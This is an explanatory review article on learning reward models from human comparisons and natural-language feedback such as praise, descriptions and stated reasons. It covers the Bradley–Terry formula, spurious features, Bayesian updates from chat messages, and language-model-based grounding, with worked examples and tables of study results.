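# Learning reward models from natural-language explanations of human judgements

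## What reward models learn from comparisons, and what an explanation adds

A reward model is a learned function that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, and returns a number estimating how much people would approve of it. Developers use reward models to train AI systems on tasks for which nobody can write down a good scoring rule, such as answering a question helpfully or handing someone a cup gently. They collect human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train the system to behave in ways that score highly.

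The human judgements used to train a reward model are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options without giving a reason. A smaller line of research also uses what people say about their judgements, including praise, corrections, descriptions, reasons and written critiques. Researchers hope that people reveal more about what they value when they explain a choice than when they only make it, so that training a good reward model takes less data.

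In an early demonstration of the comparison method, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The program fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the robot against it, and showed the person more of the pairs it was most uncertain about. The person spent less than an hour choosing. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

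Developers now train language models in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good human-written answers. They then train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started, because otherwise the training may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Comparisons suit the second stage because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

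### From choices to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden reward $r$, and that a person prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the person would pick A in roughly 73 of 100 such choices. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. In robotics, the options are usually trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps.

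Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the rewards are not, so the program looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. For $n$ comparisons, with $y_w$ the winning and $y_l$ the losing answer to a prompt $x$, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

In the example above, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Each training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the change is larger when the model had given that choice a lower probability. To build a reward model for text, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number.

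The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1. This is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Problems can arise when people's choices do not follow the model at all, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training in this case finds the closest approximation that the Bradley–Terry form allows, averaged over the pairs that people actually compared. Pairs that nobody compared have no weight in that average.

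### One bit per comparison

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. It often carries less, because the reward model can already partly predict the answer. If the model gives one option a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, the expected information in the answer is at most 0.84 bits. Some of that is noise, since annotators do not always agree. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), two annotators comparing summaries agreed on 70 per cent of a selected sample.

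The backflip shows that several hundred bits can be enough when a task is simple to judge. An answer to an open question may be preferred for its accuracy, brevity, tone or many other reasons, but the label is the same in every case. Numerical scores have a similar problem. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to imitate human users, gives the example of a simulated user who is too polite, for whom a score of 0.6 gives hardly any hint of what went wrong or how to fix it. A sentence of feedback can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix, as *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proposes a measure of how much such feedback reveals about the reward.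 Writing a sentence also takes longer than clicking, so the one-bit limit alone doesn't determine which kind of feedback is more useful for the time it takes.

### Many reward functions, one set of labels

The other weakness is ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit the same comparisons even with infinite data. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, see everything relevant and compare every possible pair, their choices still determine the best way to behave, a result that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) derives from the same line of work. The harmful ambiguity comes from the comparisons people actually collect, which cover a small and unrepresentative part of what could happen.

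Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. Suppose the reward is $a$ points for being large plus $b$ points for being red. The large red box then scores $a+b$ and the small blue box scores 0, so the labels bear only on the sum. If the sum is 2, all of the following reward functions predict the observed choice with probability 0.88, and a thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not separate them:

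| What the reward depends on | $a$ (large) | $b$ (red) | P(large red over small blue) | P(large blue over small red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Colour only | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The last column shows what happens when the robot later meets a large blue box beside a small red one. The person's reason, "because it is larger", picks out the first row. Colour is here a spurious feature: it goes along with the preferred options in the training data but is not why the person preferred them. (Hwang and colleagues also built this example as a simulated robot task.)

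Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same failure in less contrived settings. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they used a known true reward to label 52,326 comparisons and trained reward models on the labels. The models predicted held-out comparisons very well, but robots trained with them mostly failed, while robots trained on the true reward mostly succeeded.

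| Task (Tien and colleagues) | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, and gave its highest scores to a spoon moving past the mouth and behind the head. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour above the good, so weak reinforcement learning cannot explain the failures. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is poor evidence that a reward model has learned the right features, because the held-out pairs have the same gaps as the training pairs.

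For language models, the best-known spurious features are length and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways training comes to rely on them. Preferred answers may be longer on average, or length may correlate with a quality that people value and so partly predict which answer they prefer. Both depend on how the pairs were sampled, so adding more pairs from the same source does not help.

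There are also ways to correct for spurious features without explanations. In the toy-box case, one comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would be enough. Moya and colleagues do something similar for text. They add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a spurious feature, and train the model to score them equally. Another option is to penalise the feature directly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this on a small language model with a penalty for length. The answers became shorter but overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. The penalty had shifted the training pressure from length to another spurious feature, confidence.

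These remedies work only if the designer suspects the feature in advance. With an explanation, the annotator names what did matter, so the designer doesn't have to list everything that didn't. That is probably the strongest argument for collecting explanations, though the stated reason has to be the real one.

### Inferring a reward from any human signal

Comparisons come with a formula that connects them to rewards. To use words, researchers need something that plays the same part. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe: treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, assume that people tend to choose options with higher reward, and reason back from the choice to the reward. The recipe has two ingredients. One is the set $\mathcal{C}$ of things the person could have done. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which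 maps each of them to robot behaviour, because only behaviour has a reward. The probability of a choice $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)},$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the best option. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about rewards: the probability of a reward function after the choice is proportional to its probability before, multiplied by $P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C})$.

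In a pairwise comparison, the options are the two behaviours on the screen. The grounding function maps each one to itself, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With an off switch, the person can either press it or leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot stops immediately, so a press is evidence that stopping has a higher reward than carrying on.

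Language is harder, because a sentence like "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues ground the sentence in all the trajectories consistent with it and use their average reward. Working out which trajectories those are is a research problem in itself. We also don't know which other sentences the speaker considered, and a wrong guess can produce a wrong reward. Literal meaning is not enough either. A robot that never moves obeys an order not to go over the water, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said that instead. Drawing such conclusions from what a speaker chose to say is called pragmatic inference.

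A reason is even more awkward, since "because it is larger" comments on the reward function itself more than it picks out a set of trajectories. In the boxes example, suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the person cares only about size or only about colour. Both hypotheses give the observed choice a probability of 0.88, so the comparison leaves the odds even. The person then adds the reason. If people who care about size would give this reason 90 per cent of the time, and people who care about colour 10 per cent of the time, the probability that size is what matters rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This gain depends entirely on those two percentages, which are invented. Bradley–Terry supplies the corresponding numbers for a comparison, but no formula is as well established for free speech.

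### Feedback that trains no reward model

Much work on language and reinforcement learning falls outside this subject. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field, which includes commands and goal descriptions, some of which become reward code. In the Eureka system, for example, a language model writes a reward function as a program and revises it based on training results. The field also includes feedback that a model uses to revise its current output, with no lasting change to the model, and feedback that trains the model directly. Scheurer and colleagues' imitation learning from language feedback trains a model directly. A person comments on a draft, a language model writes several revisions using the comment and picks the one that best incorporates it, and the developers fine-tune the original model on that revision. Song and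 colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, likewise train models to do as well on their first attempts as they do after criticism. These methods can work well, but they do not use the feedback to fit a reward function that could score behaviour nobody has commented on.

### From a sentence to a reward

Methods that train a reward model on words differ mainly in how they get from the sentence to the score. The most direct approach parses the words into features. For example, a program links "larger" to size and raises the weight on size. This is easy to inspect, but it needs a list of features drawn up in advance, a restriction that Hwang and colleagues object to. They and others instead turn sentences and trajectories into embeddings, vectors placed so that similar things lie close together. A reason then becomes a direction in that space.

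Work on language models has mostly used two other approaches. Some researchers extract yes-or-no criteria from written critiques, such as whether an answer gives a source for each figure, and compute the score from them. Others train a generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it or picking a winner. Human explanations can serve as examples of what a good critique contains.

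## Reading praise, correction and description as evidence about rewards

The first programs that turned English into reward functions worked on commands. A robot that stores "put the block in the green room" as a reward for having the block there can plan the moves for any layout, whereas a stored list of moves stops working when someone rearranges the furniture. *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014) defined tasks as rewards in this way and used demonstrations to teach the translation. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015), the learned model also worked in new environments and on a robot with different actions.

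Researchers still did part of the grounding (linking words to things in the room) by hand. In *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017), a trained model chose a reward template such as "block in room", and a lookup table supplied the room that matched "green". In *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, Williams, Gopalan and colleagues started with a small seed lexicon, and a parser learned the remaining words from 2,037 crowdsourced commands. Each command was paired with the room's states before and after the task, and a reading of the command counted as valid only if it was false before and true after. The parser's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82 out of 1. In *From Language to Goals* (2019), Fu, Korattikara and colleagues instead represented the reward with a deep neural network. The learned rewards carried over to new tasks and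 environments, while a network that mapped commands directly to actions performed poorly.

But a command covers only one task, and people who judge behaviour also praise, complain and explain. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people write whatever they liked and tried to infer general preferences from what they wrote.

### From a chat message to a belief about rewards

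Their test was a two-player game. The learner steered a robot around a screen and collected coloured shapes. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. Colour encoded the sign of the value and shape encoded its size. After each round, the teacher could send any chat message. A program in the learner's seat has to infer from these messages what each feature is worth. It assumes a linear reward,

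$$R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi$ records which features are present and $w$ holds their unknown values. The program represents its belief about $w$ as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It processes a message as follows:

1. It splits the message into utterances at punctuation marks, because teachers often put several kinds of feedback into one message.
2. It measures the sentiment $\zeta$ of each utterance with VADER, a ready-made tool for social media text. VADER returns a number between −1 and 1, which the program multiplies by 30.
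3. It classifies the utterance as evaluative, imperative or descriptive. The classifier is a logistic regression on words and word pairs, which the researchers trained on 685 labelled utterances from pilot games. Its F1 score was 0.86.
4. It grounds the utterance in a vector $f$ that shows which features the sentiment is about.
5. It updates the belief about $w$ so that the features in $f$ account for the sentiment.

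The grounding rule depends on the form of the utterance:

| Form | Example from the game | Sentiment | What goes into $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | Feature counts of the trajectory just completed, $n_\phi(\tau)$ |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | Feature counts of the actions the utterance refers to, $n_\phi(G(u,S,A))$ |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | A 1 for each feature the utterance mentions, $I(u,\phi)$ |

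$u$ is the utterance, and $G$ is a function that finds the matching actions among all states $S$ and actions $A$. In the game, this only meant recognising references to a corner of the screen and adding up the features of the objects there. For descriptions, the researchers wrote search patterns that treat "magenta", "purple" and "violet" as names for pink. The program then scales $f$ so that its entries sum to 1, which gives every form of feedback equal weight.

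These rules act as the grounding function in the recipe from Jeon and colleagues, but they link a sentence to features instead of whole trajectories. They also simplify the feedback. For example, "Top left would have been better" compares two options, but the rule treats it as praise for the top left corner and ignores what the learner did.

The last step is Bayesian linear regression. The model assumes that sentiment is a noisy reading of the value of the target features:

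$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2).$$

With this assumption, the new mean and covariance have exact formulas:

$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{\Sigma f\,(\zeta - f^\top\mu)}{f^\top\Sigma f + \sigma^2}, \qquad \Sigma' = \Sigma - \frac{\Sigma f f^\top \Sigma}{f^\top\Sigma f + \sigma^2}.$$

The term $\zeta - f^\top\mu$ is the difference between the sentiment the teacher expressed and the sentiment the program predicted. If the two are equal, the mean does not change and only the uncertainty shrinks.

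### Why praise teaches less than a description

Sumers and colleagues gave the initial belief about each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5. About 95 per cent of the probability therefore lies between −10 and 10, the range of values that players had seen in practice. They set the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to ½.

Suppose yellow is a single feature and the teacher writes "Yellow is bad", which has a sentiment of −16. Then $f$ is 1 for yellow and 0 elsewhere, and $f^\top\Sigma f = 25$. The new mean for yellow is $25 \times (-16)/25.5 \approx -15.7$, and its variance falls to $25 - 625/25.5 \approx 0.49$, so after one sentence the program assigns a probability close to 1 to yellow being bad.

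Now suppose the teacher writes "Good job", with a sentiment of +17, after a round in which the learner collected three features in equal amounts. Each entry of $f$ is ⅓, so $f^\top\Sigma f = 25/3 \approx 8.33$. Each mean rises to $8.33 \times 17/8.83 \approx 16.0$, much like the first case, but each variance falls only to $25 - 8.33^2/8.83 \approx 17.1$. The program has a good estimate of the average of the three weights, with a variance of about 0.47, but a poor estimate of each weight, because the praise isn't tied to a particular feature.

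The covariance matrix records this ambiguity, so later messages can resolve it. If the teacher then calls one of the three features bad, with a sentiment of −16, the mean of that feature drops to about −15.1. The other two rise to about 30, because all the praise is now attributed to them. No object in the game is worth 30 points. The regression treats the warmth of a remark as a measurement of reward, and the only link between the two scales is the factor of 30, which the researchers chose by trying different values.

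How specific a description is also depends on which features the program uses. If it stores separate weights for yellow circles, yellow squares and yellow triangles, "Yellow is bad" covers three features. The arithmetic is then the same as for "Good job", with the sign reversed.

Comparative and descriptive feedback differ in a similar way in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), where a comparison concerns two particular trajectories, while a description attaches a reward to every state and action that matches it, including ones the learner hasn't encountered yet. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) examines when this breadth helps. A simulated speaker guided a learner choosing between mushrooms. An instruction to pick a particular mushroom was best when the learner was about to make one choice in front of the speaker. Describing the value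 of a feature was better when the learner would make many choices alone, because the recommended mushroom might not be there next time.

### Three learners and the people who taught them

Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The literal model is the procedure above with nothing added.

The pragmatic model adds two assumptions about how people talk. The first is that teachers who mention a feature with neutral sentiment mean that it is good. Teachers often wrote only "pink circles", for example, to mean that pink circles are good. VADER scores this as 0, which the regression would treat as evidence that pink circles are worth nothing, so the pragmatic model replaces a neutral sentiment with +15. The second assumption is that teachers mention what matters. After each update, the model makes another one with a sentiment of −30 on all the features the teacher did not mention, so that their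 weights gradually decay.

The third learner is a small neural network that does not use a lexicon or a sentiment tool, or separate feedback into different forms. It averages vectors for the words in the message, combines them with the feature counts of the last trajectory, and predicts the reward of each feature. Its training data came from games between two people. The researchers balanced high-scoring and low-scoring games, which left 388 rounds from 98 teachers. They expanded the data by swapping colours and shapes, in both objects and messages, to cover all 36 possible reward functions. They tested the network on teachers and reward functions that were not in the training data.

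In the human games, 104 pairs recruited online each played ten rounds. The learner had eight seconds per round, enough to reach one corner with five objects. Teachers gave evaluative feedback in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34 per cent and imperative feedback in 6 per cent. They tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. Imperatives were probably rare because listing the best objects takes longer than describing them. Some learners ignored the advice and some teachers misunderstood the task, but the researchers kept those games in the data.

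They then recruited another 148 people and paired each with one of the three programs. They also tested the programs on recorded messages from the human games. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds:

| Learner (Sumers and colleagues) | Live teacher | Recorded messages |
|---|---|---|
| Literal model | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic model | 42.8 | 38.2 |
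| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic model scored close to the human learners, even though only the humans saw their score after each round. It scored an estimated 7.8 points higher than the literal model (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). There was no clear difference between the literal model and the network. Live teaching had no significant effect overall, but its advantage grew over the rounds, presumably because a live teacher can respond to the mistakes a program is making.

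The researchers also gave the programs one form of feedback at a time, using messages from all the teachers. With descriptions alone, the pragmatic model scored 58.2 and the literal model 40.6. Descriptions are in principle the most specific form of feedback, but a program loses much of that advantage if it doesn't interpret "pink circles" as a recommendation. The pragmatic model scored 50.4 with praise and criticism alone and 31.7 with commands alone.

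The network learned by itself to apply praise to the features of the last trajectory and to connect colour words directly with rewards. It failed on negative descriptions, such as a remark that a colour is bad. Teachers rarely wrote these, so the network had few examples to learn from. A rule that multiplies a feature by the sentiment handles a negative description correctly the first time one appears. But the network also improved more than the other two models when the feedback came from many teachers instead of one, so individual habits of speech may have caused part of its difficulty.

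These results do not show that words are more efficient than comparisons. Nobody in the study chose between pairs of trajectories, so we can't tell how many such choices would provide as much information as one message. The setting also favoured language. The researchers picked the three colours and three shapes because they are easy to name, and the search patterns covered nearly everything a teacher might call them. Finally, the experimenters assigned the values that the teachers passed on. This let them measure accuracy, but it did not test whether people can describe their own preferences.

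### Language models in place of the lexicon

A hand-made lexicon has to be rewritten for every new task. Researchers now use large language models for most of what the lexicon, the sentiment tool and the classifier did.

Sentiment analysis is the easiest part to replace. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads a user's reaction to an AI assistant and returns 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for needing adjustment, 0 for wrong, or no score if the reaction is unclear. One version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict, which rules out sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort. A tool that adds up positive and negative words would probably score "thanks for trying" as praise.

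Reading the tone of feedback more accurately still doesn't show what the feedback is about. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studies real conversations with chatbots, and its method assumes that a comment refers to the latest answer, although users sometimes mean an earlier one. Training on this feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that reducing feedback to one number loses information, because much feedback mixes praise with criticism. Splitting a message into parts partly addresses this problem. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) uses a language model to do this and to decide whether each part should change the assistant's default behaviour, apply only in a particular context, or be ignored. For example, a factual correction should change the default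 behaviour, while an unrelated request for a poem should be ignored. The method uses the parts to train the assistant directly, without a reward model.

Language models can also set the reward weights. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a user describes a goal, such as driving as fast as possible without leaving the track. The language model proposes weights for a fixed list of reward terms, then revises them after each training run based on the agent's performance.

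Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, stay closer to the Gaussian updates of the coloured-shapes game. A person corrects a simulated car or a robot arm with a physical nudge and a remark such as "Stay away from the cones!" One call to a language model marks the features that the remark concerns. A second call proposes a change $\delta_i$ to the weight of each feature, together with a confidence. The update for feature $i$ is

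$$w_i' = w_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \delta_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}.$$

Here $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the amount by which the nudge changed the feature, $\sigma_i^2$ is the uncertainty about the remark, and $\Lambda_i$ is large for features the remark does not concern, which keeps their weights nearly fixed. When the language model is confident, $\sigma_i^2$ is close to zero and the weight moves by about $\delta_i$. When the remark is vague, $\sigma_i^2$ is large and the weight moves by about $\Delta\Phi_i/\Lambda_i$, so the nudge determines the change. The program can therefore account for how clear each remark is, whereas the coloured-shapes learners used a fixed noise variance and treated all remarks as equally clear.

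On a simulated road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the full method's error in the learned weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for a method that used only nudges. A version that updated only on the language model's proposals did about as well as the full method in the simulations, though the language model could still see what the nudge had changed. But when 15 people without special expertise drove, the full method had significantly lower error than either words or nudges alone. The simulated remarks had been about features on the program's list, such as the distance to a cone, while real drivers gave instructions like "move to the right lane", which do not correspond directly to any of those features. Results from simulated feedback may therefore make language look more useful than it is with real people. Tayal and colleagues point out that a more detailed instruction is not necessarily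 easier to ground.

QuickLAP works from a fixed list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that edits the list. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens it to electronic devices, and removes features that don't matter, such as the distance to a bowl. The model also writes the code that computes the new features. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

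In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is optimal behaviour. A language model asked to rewrite the whole list at once scored between 0.64 and 0.99, so breaking the task into separate edits helped, at least with GPT-4o, the model used throughout. However, FLEX ignores information about strength. It uses "Stay even further away from the laptop" to identify the laptop as relevant, but not to increase its weight. The language model also relies on common sense to guess that a preference about laptops applies to all electronics. Such guesses fail when someone's preferences are personal or unusual, which are the preferences a developer could least have predicted without asking.

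*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model without parsing the sentence into features. Its program learns unfamiliar video games, and its hypotheses are complete sets of rules, including what earns points and what kills the player. For each hypothesis, a language model estimates how likely someone who believed it would be to write the advice the program received. The program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the evidence from play. The language model thus supplies the kind of number that had to be invented in the toy-box example, where it was the probability that someone who cares about size would say "because it is larger". The language model is not an accurate model of human speakers, but the method only needs it to rank the hypotheses sensibly.

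Advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of attempts the program needed from 2.5 to 1.25, and the median for people from 4 to 2.25. About 11 per cent of the human messages contained errors, which could do harm. In one game, a false warning about green blocks led both a person and a program to avoid them completely for the first three attempts. The program also learned more from advice written by other copies of itself than from human advice, even when the copies based their advice on how humans had played. People wrote things like "orange is like terminator", which other people could use more easily than the program could.

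## Using what the speaker leaves unsaid

If Alice says "I ate some of the cookies", Bob concludes that she left a few. Her sentence would also be true if she had eaten them all, but then she would probably have said "all". Sumers and colleagues use this example in their mushroom study to introduce the Rational Speech Acts framework, which models such reasoning in three steps. A literal listener rules out whatever contradicts the words. A speaker picks the sentence that would tell the literal listener the most. A pragmatic listener then infers what the speaker meant from her choice of sentence.

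The reasons a person leaves out can also be informative. If someone prefers a mushroom "because of its colour and shape", a listener may conclude that its weight did not matter. A reward model that draws this conclusion learns about features nobody mentioned, but it learns something false if the person cared about weight and just didn't mention it.

### A request or a lasting preference

Suppose a customer tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is the most expensive of three. The choice by itself suggests that the customer likes JetBlue, high prices or both. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) also treat the wording as evidence, because the customer could have said "the expensive flight" but did not.

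In their model, a speaker wants to get the right flight now and also to describe preferences that will be useful later. The probability of an utterance $u$ is a mixture of these two aims:

$$p(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ holds the customer's weights for each feature and $M$ is the set of flights on offer. The action term is the probability that a customer with these weights would use $u$ to pick out the best flight in $M$. The reward term is the probability that the customer would use $u$ to describe the weights, whatever flights are on offer. $\alpha$ measures how nearsighted the speaker is. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to form a belief about $\theta$ from the utterance.

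An example with invented numbers shows what $\alpha$ does. Suppose a customer cares either only about JetBlue or only about high prices, and the assistant starts out thinking both equally likely. Either type of customer would want the same flight, and would call it "the JetBlue flight" half the time if they only wanted to identify it. When describing their preferences, the JetBlue fan would mention JetBlue 90 per cent of the time and the other type 10 per cent. After hearing "the JetBlue flight", the assistant's probability that the customer is the JetBlue fan stays at 0.5 if $\alpha = 1$, rises to 0.7 if $\alpha = 0.5$, and rises to 0.9 if $\alpha = 0$.

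To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired crowdworkers in a booking game and collected 2,568 messages from 813 games. One player received weights for eight flight features and described the best of three flights. In later rounds, the other player could guess the best flight from a new set or ask for another description. Correct guesses earned both players points, so the first player had a reason to reveal lasting preferences. The researchers then measured how often each program's estimated weights ranked the best flight first in 1,000 new sets of three, where random guessing would score 33 per cent.

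| Model (Lin and colleagues) | Accuracy on new sets |
|---|---|
| Action term only ($\alpha = 1$) | 52.8% |
| Reward term only ($\alpha = 0$) | 57.8% |
| Both terms ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 59.1% |
| Better of the two single-term models, chosen with hindsight in each round | 62.9% |

The combined model was significantly better than either term alone, though it gained only 1.3 points over the reward term. A program given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the other five would score 60.2 per cent. The wording helped most in the early rounds. Later, customers kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, while each new choice of flight gave some evidence about all the features. The 91 test games were those in which the players had scored highest, so these speakers were probably clearer than most.

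The last row of the table shows how much the assistant could still gain by recognising which kind of message it has received. This is hard even for people, because someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be saying which flight they want.

Sumers and colleagues let their listener infer the speaker's horizon, meaning how far ahead the speaker was thinking. They asked 99 people to advise tourists who would visit either one mushroom patch or several, and collected 2,772 pieces of advice. A literal listener averaged 0.79 points on future choices. A listener that inferred the horizon from the advice averaged 0.94, while two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon averaged 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the gain came from instructions, which a literal listener cannot apply to any other mushroom. However, in simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse)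 reward design* (2022), a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker intended did worse than the literal one, because it treated advice about one patch as advice about mushrooms in general.

### Turning silence into training data

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) create new comparisons from what a person leaves unsaid. They ask the person which of two mushrooms is better overall, which is better on each feature, such as colour or size, and which features mattered to the overall choice.

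The first two kinds of answer go into a joint loss. The method assumes that the reward of an option is a weighted sum of rewards for its features. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{options}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}.$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on whole options. The second applies the same formula to each feature $j$, adding $-\log \sigma\big(\hat R(a_w^j) - \hat R(a_l^j)\big)$ when the person prefers value $a_w^j$ to $a_l^j$. If someone chooses mushroom A but prefers the smell of B, the choice shows only that A is better overall, while the feature answer shows that smell counted against A. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ worked best.

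The program uses a person's description of which features mattered to create extra training pairs. For example, a person might compare two options with two features each, (0, 1) and (10, 2). They prefer the first option and say that only the first feature mattered, perhaps because it measures poison. The program then swaps the values of the second feature, which gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), and again labels the option with less poison as preferred.

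Some arithmetic shows why this helps. Suppose the reward model already has a weight of −0.2 on poison, which puts the preferred option 2 points ahead. Let $w$ be the model's weight on the second feature. The total difference in reward is then $2 - w$ for the original pair and $2 + w$ for the swapped pair.

| Weight on the unmentioned feature | Loss on original pair | Loss on swapped pair | Total |
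|---|---|---|---|
| $w = -1$ | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| $w = 0$ | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The spurious weight of −1 fits the original pair better than 0 does, but 0 fits better when both pairs are included. The second result holds whatever the size of the lead, because the loss curve is convex and the two pairs move $w$ in opposite directions. Swapping therefore pulls the weight of every unmentioned feature towards zero, although other comparisons can still outweigh that pull. Letting the weights of unmentioned features decay had a similar effect for the pragmatic learner in the coloured-shapes game.

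If $k$ unmentioned features differ between the two options, the program can swap any non-empty subset of them to create up to $2^k - 1$ new pairs. That is 1 pair for one feature, 7 for three and 31 for five. These pairs are not independent evidence, since they all depend on the same guess that the person left those features out because they didn't matter.

An unmentioned feature may be irrelevant in general, in which case the program could give it any value, or irrelevant only for the values the person saw. Suppose a customer chooses between flights costing $300 and $310 and mentions only the airline. Swapping the two prices is probably safe, but raising the price of the chosen flight to $3,000 is not. Peng and colleagues make the more cautious assumption and only swap values within the pair.

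### Mushrooms, flights and 36 people

In their simulations, each mushroom had six features with three possible values, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. The reward depended on one, three or all six features. Feature questions and swapping each improved on comparisons alone, and the combination learned fastest. The gains were largest when few features mattered, as expected, since swapping relies on features that don't matter to the person. Someone who cares about one feature leaves up to five to swap, while someone who cares about all six leaves almost none. The researchers measured learning speed by the number of pairs shown to the user. The full method needed fewer pairs, but it asks several extra questions about each one, so the results don't show that it needs less feedback in total.

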